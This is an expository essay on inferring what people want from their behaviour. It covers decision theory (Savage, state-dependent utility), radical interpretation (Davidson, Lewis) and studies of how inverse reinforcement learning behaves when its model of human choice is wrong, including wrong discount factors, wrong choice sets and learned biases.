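Suppose a 3,000-bit program describes the rules of chess and what counts as winning, and no program shorter than 100,000 bits plays as well as a particular strong player. The goal of winning then scores 97,000. The goal of making exactly this player's moves scores about zero, because describing it takes as many bits as describing the player. Indifference also scores about zero, because any trivial policy satisfies it. So does the goal of losing, because a very short program that moves at random loses more often than the player does. The score therefore rules out both the degenerate goals and the reversed one.

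Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, illustrates the same preference for simple goals. Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a varied basket. The goal "pick red things" explains her choices more simply than a list of the four items in order.

An earlier version of the proposal compares the person with randomly drawn policies, and its result depends on how they are drawn. The formula in *PreDCA Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocol* gives a goal more weight if it is simple and if few random policies serve it as well as the person does. Suppose someone makes 1,000 choices between two options, and a 300-bit program predicts them all. A policy that tosses a coin each time matches every choice with a probability of 2^(−1000). The goal "do exactly what this person does" takes only about 300 bits to describe, so its weight is about 2^700, and the formula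 again favours the degenerate goal. If simple policies are more likely to be drawn, the probability of a match rises to about 2^(−300) and the goal loses this advantage.

Kosoy's score counters the claim that all fitting explanations are equally good, but it has drawbacks. A reader of her article pointed out that a program can be very short if it simply searches every possible plan. Given unlimited time, such a program plays perfect chess, so the minimum in the formula is small and even a perfect player gets a low score. Kosoy accepts this and expects a realistic version to take computing time into account. She also withdrew a conjecture that a perfect agent's behaviour would fix its goal almost uniquely, because one can change what happens after an action the agent never takes without affecting its behaviour.

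The score also assumes that people are good at getting what they want. If the woman who says she wants to stop smoking is very good at obtaining cigarettes, that goal gets a high score. A comment on the earlier proposal raises a similar worry about happiness. The average person's behaviour may serve a crude goal, such as certain chemical states in the brain, about as well as it serves a fuller idea of happiness. The crude goal is simpler, so the formula ranks it higher, although few people would want a machine to pursue it for them.

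Kosoy herself also notes that the inference is presumably exact only for an agent that already pursues its goal almost perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. For a less effective agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better.

### Unlimited data and Hume's gap

The problem would remain even with better data and faster computers. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, illustrates this with the "easy goal inference problem": find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this version wide open. A machine could use the table to imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, it would need a model of which actions are mistakes, and Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair".

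Christiano doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not as rational choices with some noise added. If that is right, the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably never computes what the person wants, which supports Conjecture 9. It may also mean that there is no definite answer to what the person wants. The difficulty is smaller in narrow tasks such as driving across town, where people choose fairly well and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano does not expect such a simple model to be enough for designing a city or running a company.

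Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The philosopher David Hume argued that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

The comparison is only partly right, because that someone wants tea is a fact about them, not a claim about what ought to happen. If wants are facts of this kind, the theorem describes an ordinary gap in the evidence, like the pig iron prices that could not reveal the demand curve. Evidence other than behaviour might fill that gap. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her action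 is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Someone who could read the steps of that reasoning, and knew what each one referred to, might be able to tell what she wanted.

The comparison with Hume fits better if there is no fact about which of a person's actions reflect what they want and which are mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* comes close to this view. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. On the paper's account, we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, and the attribution that best predicts their behaviour need not be the right one. Calling the smoker's purchases a mistake is then partly a decision about how to treat her. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, and they infer that people already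 share many of them, because people's judgements of one another broadly agree.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" would remain even if an observer could identify everything a person wants. If the man at the buttons wants x because it will ruin his neighbour, a machine could know this for certain and still not know whether it should press a for him.

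## When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Someone who chooses perfectly can still mislead an observer, because people act on what they believe. The woman at the lift wanted to ride but took the stairs because she thought the lift was out of order. The results about optimal and softmax agents don't cover such cases, because they assume that the agent knows the environment as well as the observer does.

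Suppose the softmax man at the two buttons is unsure of the wiring. He gives probability m to the true wiring, in which a leads to x and b to y, and 1 − m to crossed wires. If he doesn't care about the buttons themselves, the value of a minus the value of b is 0.9(2m − 1)(R(x) − R(y)). He presses a 86 per cent of the time, so this difference is 1.8, and therefore

(2m − 1)(R(x) − R(y)) = 2

| His belief that a leads to x | What he wants |
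|---|---|
| 100% | x, by a margin of 2 |
| 75% | x, by a margin of 4 |
| 25% | y, by a margin of 4 |
| 0% | y, by a margin of 2 |

All four men follow the same softmax rule, so this ambiguity arises without the strange planners that Armstrong and Mindermann used to make any reward fit any behaviour. It is just as dangerous, because a machine that assumes the last man knows the wiring will press a for him and take him to x when he wanted y.

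Showing him the wires would reveal which he wants. If he wants x, he will keep pressing a, and if he wants y, he will switch to b. This works only if he believes what he sees, and only for beliefs about things that someone can show him. It would not work for a gambler betting on tomorrow's weather, because nobody can show him the weather in advance.

### Bets on the weather

Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting £10 if it rains tomorrow and getting £10 if it stays dry. The obvious conclusion is that she thinks rain has a 50 per cent chance. But if p is her probability of rain, her indifference shows only that

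p × (value of £10 in rain) = (1 − p) × (value of £10 in dry weather)

This holds if p is 0.5 and the money is worth the same whether or not it rains. It also holds if p is 0.25 and the money is worth three times as much when it rains, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. For example, Ana might sell ice cream and be short of money on wet days. Economists call a utility *state-dependent* when the value of a prize varies with the state of the world.

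Offering her more bets doesn't help. Suppose a bet f pays f(s) in state s, and Ana ranks bets by their expected utility, Σₛ p(s)u(s, f(s)). Take any other probabilities q that give every possible state some chance, and define a new utility

u′(s, c) = [p(s) / q(s)] × u(s, c)

Then q(s)u′(s, c) = p(s)u(s, c) for every state s and prize c. Each bet has the same expected utility as before, so the new beliefs and utilities predict the same choices. We can therefore infer only the product of probability and utility from her bets.

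The two explanations lead to different choices when somebody replaces Ana's beliefs with more accurate ones. Suppose a machine knows that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and it can get her either £10 if it rains or £20 if it stays dry. It should choose the £20 if money is worth the same to her in all weathers, but the £10 if money is worth three times as much to her in rain.

### Savage's axioms and the choice of currency

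The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have solved this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities represents the person as maximising expected utility. For Savage, an act is any assignment of consequences to states, and utility depends on the consequence alone.

Two of Savage's axioms concern cases like Ana's. One requires a person who prefers one prize to another to prefer it whatever the state. This excludes someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain but not in the sun, unless the modeller redescribes the prizes in terms such as "staying dry". The other requires that, given two events, she prefer to bet on the same one whatever the prize. Neither axiom excludes the Ana for whom money is worth three times as much in rain. Tripling the value of everything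 in rain does not change how she ranks prizes in each state, and she has the same preferences among bets as the other Ana. Savage gets a single set of probabilities only by requiring a utility that does not depend on the state, and Ana's choices cannot show that her real utility meets this requirement.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this criticism in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), with an example about currencies. A simplified version has two states. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first and 150 yen in the second. A trader is indifferent between receiving $1 in the first state and $1 in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, she thinks they are equally likely. But she must also be indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 150 yen in the second, since these are the same payments. If a yen is instead worth the same to her in both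 states, then 100p = 150(1 − p), and her probability for the first state is 0.6. Her preferences can satisfy both axioms in either currency, so the probability an observer attributes to her depends on which currency is used to describe the prizes.

Savage's theorem also needs acts that nobody could perform. For every consequence, it requires an act that produces that consequence in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, consider someone who thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everybody. Even a weaker version of the theorem, which needs only two such acts, requires an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Because nobody could perform that act, no real choice could reveal what this person thinks of it.

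An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent's utility does not depend on the state will infer the wrong beliefs from the agent's behaviour. If a family buys a lot of flood insurance because money would matter more to it after a flood, the observer will conclude that the family overestimates the chance of a flood.

### Interpreting a person from scratch

Philosophers met the same trade-off in the study of language. Suppose a stranger says "ukta" whenever a whale surfaces. The word may mean "whale", or it may mean "fish" and the stranger believes that whales are fish. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter who does not know the language cannot know the speaker's beliefs in detail either, and so must work out meanings and beliefs together. He compared this with decision theory, where belief and desire jointly explain a choice.

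In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) poses a broader problem. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. An observer of behaviour knows far less about Karl than this. Lewis was also not looking for a practical method.

Lewis proposed six constraints on an interpretation, two of which bear directly on belief and desire. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires us to interpret him as believing and wanting what we think he ought to. Lewis quotes Davidson's phrase for such a person, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis preferred a version of this principle that allows for Karl's history. Karl should at least roughly share our general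 way of learning from evidence and our basic values, but misleading evidence may have given him false beliefs, and his upbringing may have given him a taste for raw eel.

In the two-button example, charity lets us fill in the missing number m. If Karl has seen pressing a button lead to x a hundred times, we should assume he believes it will do so again, and we can then infer from his presses that he wants x. But charity can mislead an interpreter whose beliefs differ from the agent's. Suppose a father keeps his children away from a vaccine because he sincerely believes it is poisonous. An interpreter who charitably assumes the father knows it is safe will wrongly conclude that he doesn't care about his children's health. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that three charitable interpreters with different opinions would attribute three different sets of beliefs and desires to the same person.

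Assuming that a person is rational narrows down their beliefs and desires less than Lewis and Davidson hoped. Both relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which avoids Savage's impossible acts by assigning both probabilities and values to propositions. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson show that preferences in this theory do not even determine which of two propositions a person thinks more likely. In their example, X is the proposition that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career, and Y is the same proposition with Copenhagen in place of London. The table describes two possible Karlas, with values measured on a scale where anything already certain has a value of 0.

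| | Probability of X | Value of X | Probability of Y | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Karla | 0.20 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second Karla | 0.32 | 1.88 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The second Karla's probability for each proposition is the first Karla's multiplied by 1 + 0.2u, where u is the first Karla's value for that proposition. The second Karla's value is u divided by the same number. As long as nothing is worse than −5, the new probabilities are legitimate and the ranking of all propositions is unchanged. The two Karlas therefore have identical preferences, but the first thinks Y is more likely and the second thinks X is more likely.

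Decision theorists have found ways to remove this freedom, but these ways need information that choices don't supply. One way uses preferences between conditional statements, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An observer can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that no choice between meals would show which conditional she would rather have true.

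Lewis accepted some indeterminacy, as in the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he held that a proof that two different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known constraints would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo. He may be right that there is a fact to find, but an interpreter can't use the credo to choose between the two interpretations until somebody states the missing constraint.

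### Worlds that no choice can tell apart

Lewis himself later sketched an argument that rationality is too weak a constraint, and Williams (2016) worked it out in full in *Representational Scepticism*. In the example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end, so that the notes fly up where he can catch them. The ordinary explanation is that he wants to be rich in a world like ours and believes he lives in one. The deviant explanation is that he believes the world is normal only in a bubble around him, with nothing outside it, and wants to be rich in a world like that. Karl would hit the seesaw on either explanation.

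The proof that no other choice separates them resembles the argument about rewards for states that an agent cannot influence:

1. Sort the possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds share a cell if nothing Karl could perceive or do would distinguish them. An ordinary world shares a cell with its bubble twin.
2. Within each pair of twins, swap both the probabilities and the values. The total probability of the cell and its average value stay the same.
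3. The value of an action is an average over the cells it might lead to, so it stays the same too.
4. New evidence rules out whole cells and leaves the proportions inside the others alone. The two Karls therefore continue to agree after any experience.

Williams notes that this version depends on Jeffrey's account of rational choice. It fails under the rival account that Lewis favoured, although Williams describes ways to generalise it. The argument also assumes that Karl can directly affect only a limited range of things. If he could choose directly whether a fly near another star lived or died, his choices would reveal what he thought about distant places.

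The principle of charity would rule out the bubble, since Karl has no more reason to believe in it than we do. Whether he believes in it makes no difference to predicting what he will do. But it matters to someone who acts on Karl's behalf and can affect more of the world than he can, because the two possible Karls want different things for the world outside the bubble.

### Revealed preference and its critics

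In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on purchases alone, without asking what shoppers think. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the first, and to be consistent she must not buy the second when she can afford the first. We can test whether her purchases are consistent in this way, but they can tell us what is good for her only if she knew what she was buying. For example, a forager who picks a death cap because she thinks it is an edible mushroom has not revealed a preference for poison.

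Amartya Sen attacked the approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Two prisoners might each care only about their own sentence, and each get a shorter one by confessing, whatever the other did. They may still both stay silent because they accept a moral rule against betrayal. Someone who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they care about each other. Sen also criticised economists for ignoring what people say about themselves, which he considered good evidence.

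Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) shows that choices alone don't reveal which situations are good for a person, even if she never makes mistakes. Any behaviour, combined with any claim about which situations are good for her, is consistent with perfect rationality. Take someone who always shares when she can. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to escape guilt and be happier with no chance to share. The options themselves affect her well-being, and her choice from one set cannot show whether she would be better off with another. Asking her to choose between the sets doesn't settle it either, because she might feel guilty about avoiding the request. Economists usually assume that well-being depends only on the outcome, a claim about psychology that they have not observed.

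### Assuming that beliefs are true

To infer what people want, economists most often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about probabilities match the actual probabilities. The researcher estimates how often each action leads to each state and uses these estimates as the agent's beliefs.

Assuming rational expectations removes many unknowns. In the maze with 100 squares and four moves per square, the agent's beliefs about where each move leads contain 39,600 free numbers, 99 for each combination of square and move, while its policy supplies only 300. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption, but they still need further assumptions to determine the reward.

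If an observer assumes that an agent's beliefs are true when they are false, the observer will infer the wrong preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin discuss 16-year-olds who may underestimate how strongly addiction will affect them. An economist who assumes that they foresee it correctly will take their first cigarettes as evidence that they consider a life of smoking worth its drawbacks. There is some evidence that people misjudge the effects of addiction. Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin users to bid real money for a dose of a substitute drug on a given future date. Those who had recently had a dose bid less than those who were going without, although their present state would make no difference to how they felt on that date.

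### Fixing the want and solving for the belief

Kőszegi and Rabin suggest first inferring a person's beliefs from her behaviour in a situation where it is obvious what she wants, then using those beliefs to infer what she wants in other situations.

In their example, a woman bets on a coin that has just landed heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The second pays $2.50 more on average if the coin is fair. If every dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must think the chance of tails is more than 7/13, or about 54 per cent. After three tails she favours heads in the same way, and before any flips she takes whichever bet pays more overall. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other "due".

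*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), also by Kőszegi and Rabin, applies the discovery. In its example, someone who has seen six heads in a row asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails asks for the reverse. If we know this person expects the run to end, we can infer that they prefer blueberries. An observer who assumed rational expectations would think the two bets equally good and could not tell which berry the person prefers.

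The method assumes that money is worth the same in every state, which was false for Ana. An economist who insists that the woman's beliefs are true could still claim that, after three heads, a dollar is worth at least a sixth more to her if the coin lands tails. Her bets are consistent with this explanation, and the only objection to it is that the preference would be strange. But people can easily need money more on a rainy day. The assumption is therefore safest for coins and riskiest for illness, floods and unemployment, which change what money can do for a person.

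Professional tennis offers a case outside the laboratory in which it seems clear what a server wants. Rawat and Rust report that one can treat the reward as known, 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it, and then infer what servers believe about where to aim. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied serves to the receiver's left, right and body. If both players were playing as well as possible against each other, the server would have the same chance of winning the game with each type of serve, since otherwise the server should use the best one more often. The chances differed for most of the elite players they tested.

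Anderson and colleagues then calculated the best sequence of serves against each opponent. It would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent if Djokovic did not adapt. They don't recommend it because he eventually would. The gain is large partly because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of games. Earlier studies, one of which used nearly 500,000 serves, had found that servers were equally likely to win the point whichever direction they chose. Those studies treated each point separately, while Anderson and colleagues followed whole games and allowed a serve's success to depend on where earlier serves had gone.

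To find out why servers fall short, Anderson and colleagues fitted three models, in which the server tries to win the game, the current point or the current serve. The whole-game model, which uses the reward that Rawat and Rust describe, nearly always failed. It could account for the serves only if servers were more pessimistic about their chances than their results justified. The model that usually fitted best was one in which the server tries to win the current point but has mistaken beliefs about which serves work. Given those beliefs, planning for the whole game would have gained servers almost nothing, so Anderson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the beliefs and not to the players' ability to optimise.

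The same serves thus imply one set of beliefs if the server is trying to win the game and another if he is trying to win the point. Results on court helped the researchers choose between these goals, but only because they had specified both. If a server avoids a winning serve because it hurts his shoulder, researchers who assume he cares only about winning will infer that he doesn't know how good the serve is.

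## What happens when the model of human choice is wrong

In practice, anyone inferring rewards avoids the impossibility results by assuming a model of how people choose. That model is always wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. How much this matters depends on whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

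*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that the student's mistake is caring too much about the near future might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

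### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly which errors a model can tolerate. Let g be the planner that really turns a person's reward into a policy, and f the planner that the observer assumes. A person with the true reward R* follows the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, the observer finds a reward R_H that would produce the same policy under the assumed model:

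f(R_H) = g(R*)

If f and g differ, the model is *misspecified*. It is *robust* to the error if R_H is still close enough to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of closeness. The looser one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for a machine that will find the best policy in the same environment. The stricter one requires the rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine may end up with a policy that isn't optimal.

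The definition also requires the model to meet the chosen standard when it is correct, since a model that fails even then could pass only by luck. Finally, f must be able to produce every policy that g produces, so the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.

Some models of human choice meet the standard when they are correct. Skalse and Abate prove that such a model still meets the standard when it is wrong if and only if the person acts as the model would predict for a harmlessly altered reward. For example, a softmax agent with a higher β acts like one whose rewards are all scaled up, so an observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks policies correctly. The table gives the results for the three standard models.

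| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none |
| Softmax with the ordinary Q | any, if the person tries every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Softmax with the soft Q | no simple description | a wrong noise level |

Suppose a man presses the better of two buttons 60 per cent of the time, whatever is at stake. An observer who assumes softmax choice with β = 1 will conclude that the better button is worth 0.41 more than the other, whether the true difference is 2 or 2,000. The observer is wrong about the strength of the preference but right about which button is better. An observer who assumes the man always chooses optimally must treat every press as one of his best, and so will wrongly conclude that the two buttons are equally good.

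### Wrong discount factors and wrong transitions

Almost no model tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For the discount factor, the theorem covers every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three in the table, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. The proof again uses huge rewards that cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose two agents at the buttons have a discount factor of 0.91. The first gets 2 in x, while the second loses 910 for pressing a and gets 1,002 in x. Pressing a is worth 1.82 to both, so they behave identically, and an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 must draw the same conclusion about both. But at 0.9, pressing a is worth 1.8 under the first reward and −8.2 under the second. Button a is therefore better under the first reward and b under the second,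 so the observer's conclusion cannot agree with both.

This comparison of the rewards uses the observer's discount factor, 0.9. The model fails at the agents' own discount factor, 0.91, because rewards that the observer cannot tell apart at 0.9 then favour different buttons.

The mistake is harmless as long as the observer also plans with a discount factor of 0.9 in the original environment, because the inferred reward reproduces the agent's choices there. The mistake can cause harm when someone uses the reward with the correct discount factor or in a new environment.

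Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. The paper measures the distance between rewards instead of testing whether they are exactly equivalent. Subtracting one table of rewards from the other would not give a useful distance. Multiplying a reward by a thousand would move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward would be close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

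The STARC distance first removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies. It then scales both rewards to the same length and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses only a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies under the other.

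By this measure, any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. This follows from the argument about the two agents, because making the second agent's huge rewards even larger moves the two agents' reward functions to a distance close to 1, the maximum. Any reward function the observer infers must then be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to use the right discount factor.

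The same result holds for errors about the transitions, as a slippery grid illustrates. An agent that steps right on ice is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the two squares diagonally ahead, and the other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one agent gets 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, and it gets 1 for moving straight left and −2 for moving diagonally left. Stepping right on ice is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave identically. On a dry floor, the first would go right and the second left. An observer who mistakes the ice for a dry floor would draw the same conclusion about both agents, and so would be wrong about at least one.

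Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any kind in the predicted policy. A softmax agent presses a 50.2 per cent of the time if x is worth 0.01, and 49.8 per cent if x is worth −0.01. A slight habit of favouring one button could therefore lead the observer to infer the opposite reward, at a distance of 1 from the true one. Excluding tiny rewards does not remove the problem, because one can add potential shaping of any size to a tiny preference.

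In this last result, choosing the wrong button loses only 0.009, and shaping does not change that loss. The distance counts the mistake as a complete reversal because it measures losses relative to what is at stake. The mistake would be serious only if the person were so erratic that even a strong preference barely showed in their choices.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An obvious response is to learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated demonstrators in random mazes of 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards. They used six kinds of demonstrator: one optimal, one short-sighted, two that overvalued immediate rewards, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. The program modelled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network and worked backwards through it to infer the reward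 from behaviour. Each score is the share of the maximum true reward that a machine would collect by optimising the inferred one.

| Planner used for inference | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator with softmax noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
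| Network that starts out optimal, then adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network that adapts from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

The first two rows fit the theorems. Inference that assumes optimality fails when noise is added to an optimal demonstrator, while inference that assumes softmax choice scored at least 70 per cent with all twelve demonstrators.

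Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias improves results, but that replacing an exact calculation with a network worsens them by more. This is true for the optimal demonstrator, with whom the exact calculation scored 98.1 per cent. On average, though, the better two of the learned planners scored well above the exact calculation, which did very badly with most of the noisy demonstrators. A fairer comparison would have used an exact calculation that allowed for noise, which they did not test.

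The network with the random start learned the planner and the reward together, with nothing to keep the planner close to rational. Its rewards were almost worthless, yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other method. The exact calculation found an almost perfect reward but predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. Choosing between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have selected the one with the worst rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this outcome, in which an explanation predicts behaviour well but gets the reward wrong.

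### When irrational people reveal more

Biased people are not always harder to learn from than rational people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the two in simulation, because using volunteers would have required knowing beforehand what they really wanted. They altered the Bellman equation in eight ways to represent biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. Each of their 20 random environments had ten states and two actions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and estimated how likely each of 64 reward functions was.

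When the observer knew the person's bias, seven of the eight biases made the inferred reward function more accurate than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. The exception was a bias in how people feel about gains and losses. A strong optimist's behaviour revealed the most about their reward function.

A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In one driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, so their behaviour shows the preference. A softmax agent's lapses are informative for the same reason.

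This advantage depends on having the right model. When the observer treated a biased person as rational apart from random noise, the observer's beliefs could end up worse than they were at the start. Knowing the type of bias and only roughly how strong it was still gave better results than assuming noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend modelling known biases even when the details are uncertain.

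### Mistaking which options the person had

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

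Simulations tested how such mistakes affect the robot's reward. Simulated people crossed four grids with patches of lava, each choosing the best path from a limited set. The robot inferred the person's reward by assuming they had chosen from a different set, then planned its own path. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set, so it is negative if the mistake helps. Each average covers 24 cases.

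| The robot's mistake | Did the person have the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| It misses some of the person's options | yes | 0.04 |
| It imagines extra options | yes | −0.04 |
| It does both | yes | −0.001 |
| It imagines extra options | no | 0.23 |
| It does both | no | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a typical mistake made no difference to the robot's path. The average in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret, and one case, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it. In the worst cases, the person picked the best of several bad paths, and the robot compared that path only with better ones. The robot then inferred the opposite of what the person wanted, for example that they liked long paths through lava.

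Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average regret is exactly zero when the person would choose the same path from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order, because swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. Real mistakes need not balance this way. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume they should stop at a goal. The robot did not account for this, and its regret was 0.67.

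They advise assuming that the person had many options, since imagining extra ones did less harm in these tests than making both mistakes together. This advice would not help the shopper, because the robot already assumed that she had seen everything on the shelf. It needed to know that she had noticed only one packet.

### Worst cases and ordinary errors

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) makes the most direct case for optimism, but it begins with a pessimistic theorem about actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any finite set of demonstrations, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward is very far from the inferred one.

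The proof uses a hypothetical person who fits the model except for an extreme preference for tiny ranges around the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might turn the wheel to almost exactly 12 degrees far more often than to 11.9 or 12.1, but only if they dislike speed. If the data contain a turn of 12 degrees, the observer may be badly misled. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice because it has to match the particular data the observer collected.

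They then prove that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, averaged over the states the person visits. The main condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c, as a function of the unknown numbers in the reward. Each action is then evidence for one region of possible rewards. The condition can fail even in a grid of nine squares. In one such grid, going up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have either a low or a high reward, and a small error in the model could switch the observer's inference from one to the other.

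Hong and colleagues also show that when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, the resulting divergence is at most proportional to the error. This bound is very loose. If the two-button agent has a discount factor of 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.9, the bound is about 9, while the actual divergence is about 0.00002.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a tiny error in the discount factor can be disastrous, because the two results assume different things about the possible rewards. If the observer knows that the agent cares only about x, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.91 means inferring that x is worth 2.02 instead of 2. If any reward is possible, the observer may infer a reward function with enormous amounts that cancel out at 0.9 but not at the agent's actual 0.91.

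Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the data point to a single reward. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real applications. They accept that their own analysis concerns the worst case, and that restricting the possible rewards may remove the worst examples. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. A reward built from a few well-chosen features, such as time and distance, leaves little room for enormous amounts that cancel out, and much less than a reward with millions of free parameters.

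Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic view for simple rewards. The only unknown was the value of the goal in three small mazes and the position of the landing pad in a moon-landing game. The simulated players underestimated the risk of slipping, were short-sighted, misjudged their engines or had not finished learning the game. In every case, a small divergence between the model and the player led to a small error in the inferred reward.

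Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers tried a series of models, starting with near-perfect play and mixing in more and more of the imitation program. The estimates of the pad's position improved as the models played more like the human players.

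This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because there was only one unknown number and each model improved by moving straight towards the recorded behaviour. A psychologist who improves a model of human choice may correct one bias and exaggerate another, so the inferred reward may improve less steadily.

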